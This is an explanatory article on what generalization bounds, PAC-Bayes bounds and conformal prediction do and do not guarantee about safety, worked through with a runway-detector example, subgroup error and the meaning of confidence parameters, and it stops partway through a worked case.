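# What Generalization Bounds Do and Do Not Guarantee About Safety

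## What a generalization bound states

A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be inferred about new data from a finite sample. It puts an upper limit on how often a machine learning model will err on new inputs, given how often it erred on the sample. The limit depends on assumptions and has a stated probability of being wrong.

A generalization bound limits an average error rate. Whether that rate makes an aircraft safe, for example, depends on facts that are not in the theorem. *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) presents bounds as a way to supply the "safety guarantees" on future performance that high-stakes uses of neural networks require. *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, a set of lecture slides by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, warns that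 practitioners sometimes understand these bounds poorly.

The modern theory dates from 1971, when Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that, for suitably restricted families of models, the error rates of all the models on a large sample are simultaneously close to their true error rates. In 1984, Leslie Valiant asked when an efficient algorithm can learn, in a setting now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Researchers often call generalization bounds PAC bounds for this reason, as *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) notes. David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in papers from 1998 and 1999.

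### Data, model, loss and error

A runway detector is software that marks the runway in images from a camera on an approaching aircraft. Its developers start with *training data*, images in which people have already marked the runway correctly. In training, they use a computer to search a set of candidates, the *model class*, for one *model*, a fixed rule that turns any image into an answer. In a neural network, each setting of the numerical weights is one candidate, so the class is enormous.

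A *loss* scores each answer. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It needs an agreed rule for how far off a marking may be before it counts as wrong. Other losses often fit the problem better. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner. A missed fire costs the owner the house and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so a loss of 1 for each would describe the owner's problem poorly. Training also often replaces the error that matters with a *surrogate loss* that is easier to optimize.

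The *distribution*, written D, is a probability law over pairs of image and correct answer. Both the data at hand and the images from future flights are assumed to come from D. Nobody knows D. The *true error* of a model, also called its risk, is its average loss over D. With the zero-one loss, this is the probability that the model gets the next image from D wrong. The *empirical error* is the model's average loss on a finite sample, and anyone who has the sample can compute it.

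The *generalization gap* is the true error minus the empirical error on the training data. It can be large. Seldin's example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the training examples and gives each new input the answer of the most similar one. This rule is almost never wrong on its own training data, since the stored example most similar to each input is the input itself, so its low training error is no evidence of how accurate it will be on new inputs.

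A generalization bound has two parameters. The *error tolerance*, epsilon (ε), is the maximum true error if the bound holds. The *confidence parameter*, delta (δ), is the maximum probability, over the draw of the data sample, that the bound is false. A bound with δ = 0.05 holds "at 95% confidence".

### Zero errors in 299 images

Suppose the developers have frozen the finished detector. They then collect a *holdout set* of 299 new images that played no part in training or in the choice of model. The images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution D. The detector gets all 299 right.

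To see what follows, assume that the detector is in fact worse than 1%, with a true error p above 0.01.

1. Its chance of a right answer on one image is 1 − p, which is less than 0.99.
2. The images are independent, so the chances multiply, and the chance of 299 right answers is (1 − p)^299, which is less than 0.99^299.
3. 0.99^299 is about 0.0495.

A detector with a true error above 1% therefore passes this test less than 5% of the time, so zero errors in 299 images support the claim "true error at most 1%" at 95% confidence. With 298 images, this probability could be as high as 0.05004, just over the 5% limit. The result is a small but complete *certificate*, meaning a bound evaluated on actual data and presented as evidence about one system. It is referred to below as the running certificate.

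Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, connects this reasoning to the confidence intervals that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 and states it for any number of errors. The bound is the largest true error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer would still occur with probability at least δ. If the detector had missed one of the 299 images, the bound would be about 1.6%. Langford recommends this calculation over the common practice of reporting an average plus or minus two standard deviations. With zero observed errors, that practice gives an interval of zero width, even though a finite test cannot prove that the true error rate is zero.

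The tightness of the certificate depends on the theorem as well as the detector. A more general result, Hoeffding's inequality, covers any loss between 0 and 1 and any empirical error. It adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the empirical error on n examples. For the same detector and 299 images, it gives a bound of 7.1%, and a bound of 1% would take 14,979 images without an error. Both bounds are correct, and the looser one does not mean the detector is worse.

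### Bounds computed on the training data

Developers cannot train on holdout images, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues say usually make up 10 to 35 percent of the data. Developers cannot avoid holding images out by applying the same argument to the training images. The argument requires a detector that was fixed before the images arrived, whereas training picks the detector because it does well on those images.

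Suppose each model in a class of 2^20 (about a million) errs on 4% of images. Any single model has about a 5 in a million chance of getting all 299 images in a sample right, so about five models can be expected to do so. A developer who trains on those images will select one of these five models and report zero errors. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot from each candidate, with enough poor archers that one of them hits the bull's eye.

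The repair is the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of any of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Call a model bad if its true error exceeds ε, and write |H| for the number of models in the class. One particular bad model gets n independent training examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad models, so the probability that any of them has a perfect score is below |H| × e^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

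n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, no bad model has a perfect score. In that case, any model with a perfect score that training returns has a true error of at most ε.

For 2^20 (about a million) models, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.86 + 3.00, and the formula gives 1,686 images. That is less than six times the 299 needed for a single fixed model, because the number of images grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so each doubling of the class adds about 69 images. Even with logarithmic growth, the number becomes very large for neural networks. A network with one million weights stored at 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the formula gives about 2.2 billion images.

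Some such term is unavoidable. Seldin imagines a learner that must predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n of them drawn at random, and the hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of answers to students. Some assignment always fits the sample perfectly. But the learner can only guess for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so the expected true error is at least one quarter. The class has 2^(2n) members, so the formula gives a limit above 138% for every n. A limit of 100% or more is called a *vacuous bound* because it rules out no possible error rate.

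Developers can also divide δ unequally among the models. In what Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, they give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most one, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. The bound is then tighter for models that seemed plausible beforehand and so received larger weights. Langford proves that nobody can improve this bound significantly without further information about the learning problem.

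### The order of the quantifiers

The step from one model to a whole class appears in the theorem as a change in the order of its parts:

- Holdout bound: for every model h, Pr(true error of h ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Training-set bound: Pr(for every model h in the class, true error of h ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ.

In both bounds, Pr is the probability over the draw of the sample. Under the holdout bound, each model has a set of unlucky samples on which its score is misleading, and these sets may differ between models. Gerchinovitz and colleagues point out that for K models the sets may have a combined probability of up to K times δ. At δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 with twenty models, so the bound no longer guarantees anything about all of them together. Under a training-set bound, a single set of unlucky samples, with total probability at most δ, covers all the models, so the developers can look at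 the data before choosing a model.

Both statements also hold implicitly for every distribution D, so they can be used without knowing D, which is their main practical attraction. Training-set bounds tend to be loose partly because they must hold for the worst-case distribution and the worst-case model in the class. For infinite classes, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of models with the number of different ways the class can label n points. The required sample size then grows with the VC dimension, a measure of the class's richness.

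### PAC-Bayes bounds and conformal prediction

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of models with a distance between two probability distributions over models. The developers fix the first, the *prior*, before they see the data. Training produces the second, the *posterior*, which favours models that did well. The bound applies to a *randomized predictor*, which draws a fresh model from the posterior for each prediction. In one simple form that Seldin gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors at once, the average true error is at most the average empirical error plus √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Seldin compares a class-counting bound to a buffet where guests pay at the door, and a PAC-Bayes bound to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for what they took. The method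 works for models with real-valued weights. It also copes well with many near-identical models, a case for which *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) calls the union bound "quite crude". A PAC-Bayes bound is not always tighter than a class-counting bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a case with two models and 500 examples, in which one model makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. A standard PAC-Bayes bound gives 6.2% at 95% confidence, while the finite-class formula with the zero-one loss gives 0.74%.

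*Conformal prediction* changes a trained model's output from a single answer to a set of answers, without changing the model itself. For the runway detector, the set could be a region around the predicted position. In the usual method, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe, the developers take a calibration set of n fresh examples and record, for each, the size of the smallest region that would have contained the correct answer. They sort these sizes and use the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they will accept. With 299 calibration images and α = 1%, that is the 297th smallest. The region for a new image then contains the correct position with probability at least 99%, provided that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This probability is an average over both new images and calibration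 sets, so there is no separate δ. This makes it a *marginal guarantee*, as opposed to a *conditional guarantee*, which would hold for a given image, group or training sample. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the region, so a poor detector can meet it by producing large regions.

### The full statement

"At most 1% at 95% confidence" is shorthand. The running certificate rests on a theorem which states that, for every distribution D, any detector fixed before the draw whose average zero-one loss over D exceeds 1% has less than a 5% probability of making no errors on 299 independent images from D. Each component of this statement can go wrong in a different way.

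| Component | In the running certificate | How readers can mistake it |
|---|---|---|
| Which probability | At least 95%, over the draw of the 299 images | They take it for a 95% chance that this particular detector, having passed, has an error of at most 1%. |
| Which average | Over all images from D | They take 1% as a ceiling for every airport, every kind of weather and every single approach. |
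| Which loss | Zero-one: every wrong answer counts as 1 | They take a limit on the number of errors for a limit on harm, although a marking just outside the tolerance and a marking on a motorway count the same. |
| Which predictor | The frozen detector that took the test | They extend the result to a retrained or compressed version. |
| Which data process | Independent images from the same D that supplies future flights | They count 299 consecutive frames of one video as 299 images. |
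| What was fixed in advance | The detector, the number of images and the rule for passing | They accept the certificate although the developers tried several detectors on the same images and kept one that passed. |

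## Average error versus the error on one input or one group

The running certificate limits the detector's error averaged over all images from D. A pilot descending through snow needs to know the error in snow. The certificate limits that error too, but the limit is looser the rarer snow is in D.

### The ε/p calculation

Let G be a group of inputs that makes up a share p of D, and suppose the true error is at most ε. The true error is a weighted average:

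true error = p × (error in G) + (1 − p) × (error outside G).

The second term cannot be negative, so p × (error in G) is at most ε, and the error in G is at most ε/p. Nothing tighter follows from the bound alone, because a detector that makes all its errors inside G can reach this limit. For the running certificate, with ε = 1%, the limits are:

| Share of approaches in the group | Highest error in the group that a 1% average allows |
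|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Suppose that 1% of approaches take place in snow, and that the detector fails on all of them and on no others. Its true error is exactly 1%, so a guarantee that the true error is at most 1% holds even though the detector always fails in snow.

This detector would earn its certificate only 4.95% of the time, when none of the 299 images shows snow. The test offers much less protection against rarer conditions. If only 0.2% of approaches are in snow, a detector that always fails in snow passes about 55% of the time, because that is how often 299 images contain no snow. The certificate is still correct, because the detector's true error is 0.2%.

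Developers could try to protect the snow approaches by setting a stricter limit on the average error. If snow makes up 1% of D, limiting the error in snow to 1% requires ε = 0.01%, which takes 29,956 images without an error. Testing the detector on snow images alone takes 299, but developers can do this only if they thought of snow beforehand.

### Hidden stratification

Developers often don't know which groups to test. In medical imaging, a labelled category can contain unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently, a problem called *hidden stratification*. In one experiment in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues tested a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist marked which of the test images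 with pneumothorax showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87 over all the images, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Most of the positive images showed a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the good results on patients who had already been treated, rather than the results on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis was still useful.

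The same paper discusses ways to find such subgroups, including asking experts to list them in advance and looking for patterns in the model's errors. The second method doesn't help with the running certificate because the detector made no errors on the 299 images.

### Why no method can cover every input without assumptions

A guarantee for every single input would make it unnecessary to name groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) examine how close a method can come to this. They study prediction sets, such as those that conformal prediction returns, and precisely define the marginal and conditional guarantees, which they call coverage. Below, C(X) is the set that the method returns for input X, Y is the correct answer, and α is, as before, the accepted failure rate.

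- Marginal coverage: for every distribution D, Pr(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.
- Conditional coverage: for every distribution D and almost every input x, Pr(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. In both definitions, the probability is also over the data that the method used. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. By the ε/p calculation, this can happen if patients under 25 make up at most 5% of all patients.

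Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) had already shown that when no single input has positive probability, a method that achieves conditional coverage for every distribution must return sets of infinite expected length at almost every input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof, which applies to the runway detector as follows.

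1. Pick any image x and any runway position y, however absurd. Alter D slightly, so that a draw returns the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability w and otherwise comes from D as before.
2. Under the altered distribution, image x has positive probability, and its correct answer is y. A method with conditional coverage for every distribution must therefore include y in its region for x with probability at least 1 − α.
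3. A sample of n images contains the planted pair with probability at most nw. With 299 images and w at one in a million, this is 0.03%. The method almost always sees the data it would have seen under D, so under D it must also include y with probability at least 1 − α − nw.
4. This holds for every w above zero, however small, so the probability under D is at least 1 − α.

Since y could be any position, the region for x must include each possible position with probability at least 1 − α. A method could do equally well without looking at the image, by returning all positions with probability 1 − α and none otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this result holds for every D in which no single input has positive probability. The proof therefore rules out a method that returns small regions when D is well behaved and large ones only when it is not.

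Barber and colleagues then ask whether it helps to drop the guarantee for rare groups. They require coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share p of the inputs. An easy way to meet this requirement follows from the ε/p calculation: run an ordinary marginal method at a failure rate of αp. For α = 5% and p = 10%, the method would return 99.5% intervals instead of 95%.

Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. Let L(1 − β) be the shortest average length with which someone who knew D could achieve marginal coverage of 1 − β. Then the expected length of the method's sets is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

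(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαp).

At c = 1, this is L(1 − αp), the length for the easy solution. Smaller values of c give an even stricter marginal method that sometimes returns an empty set. For the runway detector with α = 1% and p = 1%, the easy solution needs 99.99% marginal coverage, so the standard conformal method needs at least 9,999 calibration images before it can return anything smaller than the whole image.

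The proof relies on the freedom to choose any group. An interval would normally leave out the 10% of cases whose answers are most unusual given their inputs. These cases do not form a group of inputs, because the same input might have come with an ordinary answer. In a finite collection of cases from D, however, no input occurs twice, so some set of inputs picks out exactly the unusual cases. Barber and colleagues construct a distribution on a very large collection of this kind, which is hard to tell apart from D using a sample of n examples. Under that distribution the unusual cases do form a group, so the method must cover 95% of them, which requires very wide intervals.

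A similar problem arises for a detector that gives a single answer for each image. If each image has one correct answer, the detector's error on a given image is either 0 or 1. Results on 299 other images can indicate which it is only if some assumption connects those images to this one. A common assumption is smoothness, meaning that the distribution of answers changes gradually as the input changes. Barber and colleagues cite work that achieves conditional coverage under such assumptions as the sample size grows to infinity. The smoothness assumption needs separate justification, because a finite sample cannot show what happens at inputs it does not contain.

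### Groups named in advance

Developers can again get useful guarantees when they name the groups before seeing the test data and each group is common enough. For an error certificate, they can run the 299-image test separately in each group. For all K certificates to hold together at 95% confidence, the union bound requires each to hold at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/K. Ten groups then need 528 images each, and a thousand groups need 986 each. The number of images needed per group therefore grows slowly as groups are added, but rare groups require drawing many more images in total. If the developers draw images at random and 1% show snow, they need about 52,800 images to get 528 with snow.

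Conformal prediction has an equivalent for groups that do not overlap, called Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it needs about 1/α examples per group to be useful. At α = 1%, if a group has fewer than 99 calibration images, the prediction region for any new image in that group is the whole image. The groups can also depend on the correct answer, such as the position of the runway.

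Real groups overlap. For example, an approach can be in snow, at night and towards a short runway. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and give each input the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. How useful the resulting intervals are depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide in every possible way. If it is well below pn/(log n)², the intervals are close to the best of their kind. If the groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 inputs in every possible way, the method cannot improve on the easy solution, at least when the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data.

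Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, consider that approach too conservative and sometimes infeasible to compute. They start from a different way of writing conditional coverage. Let H be 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not. Exact conditional coverage of 1 − α at almost every input is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (H − (1 − α))] = 0 for every weighting function f,

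where E is the average over data and new inputs. With only the constant function f = 1, the condition reduces to marginal coverage. With functions that equal 1 inside a named group and 0 outside it, the condition becomes coverage in each group. Other choices of f represent changes in the mix of inputs, a matter for the section on how the data arise.

For any finite list of groups, overlapping or not, the basic version of their method has coverage in each group between 1 − α and

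1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1)p).

The lower limit holds at every sample size. The upper limit prevents the method from meeting the guarantee with needlessly large regions. With ten groups, a failure rate of 10%, a snow group with p = 1% and 99,999 calibration images, coverage in snow lies between 90% and 91%. With 9,999 images, the upper limit rises to 100%, so the theorem no longer rules out needlessly large regions in snow. These coverage figures are averages over calibration sets, as in other conformal guarantees.

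Gibbs and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each input was a number between 0 and 5. The groups were all 55 intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.5, and the target failure rate was 10%. Standard conformal prediction met the target on average over all inputs but not in every interval. A randomized version of their method achieved exact coverage in every interval. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to groups that depend on both input and answer, and to probabilistic group membership. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) seeks similar guarantees for risks other than a missed answer.

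In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration*, a related idea from theoretical computer science for models that report probabilities. It requires those probabilities to be approximately correct within every group on a list. Suppose the detector also reports how likely its marking is to be right. Among the snow images for which it reports 99%, about 99% of the markings must be right, and the same must hold for every other group and reported value. A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, only requires the reported probabilities to be right on average in each group. Gibbs and colleagues note that their condition on f has the same form.

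Multicalibration does not lower the error rate. A detector that always fails in snow can satisfy it by reporting a probability of zero on every snow image. That would still help a cockpit crew, who would know to ignore the marking.

*Multi-group learning*, which Rothblum and Yona studied in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021), concerns the error itself. The goal is one predictor whose error in every listed group is only slightly above that of the best model in the class for that group. The guarantee is relative, so if every model in the class fails on half of the snow images, the predictor may too. The amount of data needed again depends mainly on the number of examples in the smallest group, and it grows logarithmically with the number of groups.

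All of these methods need a list of groups, or of functions that play the same role. None of them would have protected the patients without chest drains unless someone had listed those patients as a group.

### Guarantees for every state of a moving system

When a system moves, each state it reaches is a new input, so a guarantee for one state at a time may not be enough. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, study systems whose next state depends on the current state and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. They assume the equations of motion are known but the distribution of disturbances is not. Their method uses a sample of M disturbances to compute a *barrier function*, which is positive on a certified region inside the safe set. The aim is for a system that starts in this region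 to stay there at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε.

They prove two versions of the guarantee, which differ in the same way as the holdout and training-set bounds, with states in place of models:

- Pointwise: for every state x, Pr(the next step from x is safe with probability at least 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Uniform: Pr(for every state x, the next step from x is safe with probability at least 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

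The outer Pr is over the sample of disturbances, and both versions apply to states in the certified region. Suppose the states are points on a circle, and every sample makes the certificate wrong on an arc that covers 0.1% of the circle and is equally likely to lie anywhere. Any fixed state falls inside the arc with probability 0.1%, so the pointwise guarantee holds at 99.9% confidence. But every sample has a bad arc somewhere, so there is no confidence that the certificate is right for every state, and a system that moves around the circle may enter the arc.

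For this reason, Wu and colleagues say their pointwise result does not directly extend to several steps. The uniform result does, and it implies that the probability of staying in the region for k steps is at least (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, this lower bound is 95.1% for five steps and 36.6% for a hundred.

One might expect the uniform guarantee to need more data. In this case it needs less, because it uses an extra assumption. The pointwise result requires

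M ≥ (5/ε) × (ln(4/δ) + N ln(40/ε)),

where N is a VC dimension. The uniform result requires

M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the barrier function, which must enter linearly. For ε = 1%, δ = 0.1% and N = m = 15, the pointwise formula gives 66,353 disturbances and the uniform one 4,382. With linear coefficients, each sampled disturbance becomes a single convex constraint that applies to all states at once, so uniformity over states costs nothing extra.

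The uniform guarantee can still fail to certify any states. In a two-variable example, the uniform method certified about 65% of the safe set at ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, while a method that allows for every possible disturbance certified 45%. In a model of a jet engine, the uniform method certified no states for any ε up to 0.99, so Wu and colleagues had to use another method, with a pointwise guarantee for one step.

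These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Wu and colleagues assume much more about how the data arise. They assume that disturbances follow the same distribution in every state, and that the effect of any disturbance in any state can be calculated from known equations. A disturbance observed in one state is therefore informative about every state. An image of a runway in sunshine has no such known connection to an image of the same runway in snow.

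### "Probably approximately global" robustness

A classifier is robust around an input if small changes to the input do not change the predicted class. The theorem in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) supports a weaker statement about robustness than the one the paper makes. Blohm and colleagues write that they can give a high-probability lower bound on robustness "for each point in the input space", which sounds like a guarantee for every input.

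The method draws random inputs and records the classifier's confidence on each one. It also uses a separate tool to measure the distance from each input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. For a new input, the method returns the smallest distance among the sampled inputs on which the classifier was at least as confident.

The theorem covers all combinations of a confidence level κ and a distance ρ at once, as long as a share of at least p_min of inputs has confidence κ or higher. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the following holds for every such combination. If no sampled input with confidence of at least κ has a distance below ρ, then

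Pr(distance below ρ, given confidence of at least κ) < ε/p_min.

The ε/p calculation also applies here, with confident inputs as the group. In one set of experiments, ε was 0.01%, p_min was 1% and δ was 1%, which required 989,534 sampled images. The theorem then limits the share of insufficiently robust inputs to 1% among all inputs above the confidence level κ. It does not limit the probability for a single input, or even for the inputs whose confidence is exactly κ.

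A second result in the paper is closer to how a reader would use the method. It bounds the probability that a new random input is less robust than the value the method returns for it. The bound is ε times the number of distinct values the method can return, which was at most 60 in the experiments, so with ε = 0.01% the failure probability is below 0.6%. This limit is informative, but it is still an average over inputs. If snow images made up 1% of the distribution, up to 60% of them could be less robust than stated.

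The meaning of "robust" also depends on the method used to measure the distance. Many of the experiments used an adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to the input that alters the answer. The attack can miss the smallest such change and so overestimate the distance.

Blohm and colleagues checked the guarantees in 230 runs on 40 neural networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. Of these, 211 runs were consistent with the guarantees on 10,000 unseen test images per dataset. One digit-recognition network had violations in six runs, five of which used the same split of the data. Blohm and colleagues suggest that the sample in that split may have differed from the true distribution, because they made the sampled images by adding random noise to existing ones. These checks count violations among all test images or among those above a confidence level, so they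 would not reveal a small group of images on which the stated robustness is usually wrong.

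## What the confidence parameter means

The 5% in the running certificate is a property of the test. Suppose a laboratory repeats the test many times on the same frozen detector, each time with 299 new images from D, and certifies "true error at most 1%" whenever the detector makes no errors. If the true error is above 1%, every certificate is false, but fewer than 5% of the repetitions produce a certificate. If the true error is 1% or less, no certificate is false. In both cases, δ limits the long-run rate of false certificates to less than 5% of all repetitions.

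Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, checked such a rate by experiment. They computed limits on a robot's cost or failure probability from a finite number of simulated runs. With δ set to 20%, they computed four kinds of limit from 100 runs each, repeated this 1,000 times with new runs, and compared the results with the true values, estimated from 10,000 runs. Some limits were too low, but never more than 20% of any kind.

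The rate of false statements can be far below δ. In the running certificate, this rate comes close to 5% only when the detector's true error rate is just above 1%. A detector that errs on 2% of images passes the test 0.24% of the time, and one that errs on 5% passes about once in 4.6 million tests.

### Failures in use, shares of inputs and later surprises

The detector's chance of failing on a single image from D is its true error, not the 5% set by δ. Its chance of failing at least once also depends on how many images it processes. If the true error is 0.5%, the certificate is true, but the detector will still make at least one mistake over 1,000 independent images with probability 99.3%, whatever the value of δ.

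The 5% refers to samples of 299 images, but readers may also take it as a share of inputs and conclude that the detector works on 95% of images or that the 1% limit applies to only 95% of them. The share of images on which the detector fails is the true error, which ε limits. If the developers draw an unlucky sample, the whole certificate is false.

δ refers to the draw of the original 299 images, so it is not a margin of error that more deployment will reveal. If an airline installs the same detector on 20 aircraft and their images come from D, the certificate is either true for the whole fleet or false for the whole fleet, rather than false for one aircraft in 20. Which of these holds was already fixed on the day of issue. In service, the observed error rate will settle near the true error, whether that is 0.2% or 1.5%, and the airline can use those observations for a new certificate with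 its own δ. If the airline instead had 20 different detectors, each tested on its own images, then on average at most one of the 20 tests would produce a false certificate.

### The chance that a given certificate is false

A detector that has passed the test does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the 1% limit. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 detectors, each on a separate set of 299 fresh images, and that 990 have a true error of 1.5% and the other 10 make no errors.

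| True error | Candidates | Chance of passing | Expected number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 990 | 1.09% | 10.8 |
| 0% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The laboratory issues about 21 certificates, and about 11 of them, or 52%, are false. The guarantee still holds, because only 1.1% of the tests on bad detectors produced a false certificate. The laboratory has done nothing improper, such as testing many detectors on the same images and keeping the best, which is a separate problem.

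The two percentages have different denominators. Vincent and colleagues prove that their test accepts an unsafe robot control policy with probability at most δ. A buyer wants to know the probability that an accepted policy is unsafe. To convert one probability into the other, the buyer needs the *base rate*, here the share of bad detectors among the candidates. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates never erred and the rest had an error of 1.5%, about 1.1% of the certificates would be false. If all 1,000 had an error of 1.5%, the laboratory would issue about 11 certificates, all of them false.

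If the test uses 598 images instead of 299, a detector with a 1.5% error rate passes about 0.012% of the time. In the original mix of candidates, the share of certificates that are false then falls from 52% to about 1.2%.

A statement about the probability that this particular detector meets the limit is *Bayesian*. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the detector's true error before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each possible error p by (1 − p)^299, the chance of passing with that error, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the prior puts 99% on an error of 1.5% and 1% on an error of zero, so a detector that passes has a 48% chance of meeting the limit.

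Suppose instead that every true error between 0 and 100% is equally likely beforehand. After 299 right answers, the probability that the error is at most 1% is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95.1%. The misreading can look harmless here because this is almost exactly the confidence level. The uniform prior and the example's prior both give the detector a 1% chance of meeting the limit before the test. Under the uniform prior, however, most bad detectors err on tens of percent of images and almost never pass. In the example, they all have an error of 1.5%, and about one in 92 passes. A Bayesian statement therefore depends on both the share of good detectors and how bad the others are, especially those just above the limit.

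Developers might base a prior on the service records of earlier detectors built in the same way. Without such records, they can choose one by judgement, but the answer then depends on that judgement. The *frequentist* statement, which is about rates over repeated samples, needs no prior, but it gives no probability for the detector at hand. PAC-Bayes bounds are also frequentist, despite their name. Their prior does not have to express anyone's beliefs about error rates, and their δ is still a rate over data samples.

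### Why a tiny δ is cheap

For a test without errors, the number of images needed is

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

which is close to ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. Vincent and colleagues give the same formula in a slightly different notation. Because δ enters only through a logarithm, it is much cheaper to reduce than ε.

| δ | Images needed for ε = 1% | Images needed for ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | 29,956 |
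| 0.1% | 688 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | 1,375 | 138,149 |
| 10^−16 | 3,666 | 368,396 |

At ε = 1%, cutting δ tenfold adds about 229 images to the number required, while cutting ε tenfold multiplies that number by about ten. Developers who have 3,666 images without an error can advertise a confidence of 99.99999999999999%, but only that the detector errs on at most one image in a hundred. At 95% confidence, the same images would support an error rate of at most 0.08%, which is probably more useful to a pilot.

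Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, study neural networks that steer a system and mark the starting states from which it should stay safe. In one example, three simulated cars must avoid each other. Lin and Bansal sampled 3,684,118 starting states from those marked safe, simulated each one, and found 731 failures. This implies, with 90% confidence, that at most 0.021% of the states marked safe are actually unsafe. At δ = 10^−16, the value they use in most of the paper, the same formula gives about 0.027%.

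They write that, with δ this small, the remaining uncertainty about the sample "does not have any practical importance". That is fair, but a limit of 0.027% still allows 270 unsafe states in every million, and about 200 per million failed in the simulations. It is easy to confuse δ with this limit. In the caption to a graph of this example, Lin and Bansal use the word "confidence" both for the 90% and for the 99.979% of states that are safe.

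A tiny δ also covers only the chance of drawing an unlucky sample. Vincent and colleagues assume that their simulator matches the real robot exactly, and they acknowledge that this never quite holds. δ does not include the chance that such an assumption fails, which is probably far greater than 10^−16.

### A dispute over safety certificates for controllers

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that three papers on the safety of controlled systems misread a confidence guarantee. Two are the papers by Vincent and colleagues and by Lin and Bansal. The third, *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024), computes safe starting states for robots whose equations of motion are unknown, including a simulated four-legged robot. All three make claims of the form "the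 probability of failure is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ."

The guarantee comes from training-conditional conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced in 2012. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it has a separate δ. The user fixes α and ε before seeing the N calibration examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the prediction set then contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. The value of δ is the probability of at most J failures in N trials when each trial fails with probability ε, where J = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ − 1.

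Coppola and Mazo examine the case with only two outcomes, safe and unsafe. Let b be the unknown probability that a random starting state is unsafe, and suppose there are two calibration states.

1. The method gives each possible outcome a score, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.
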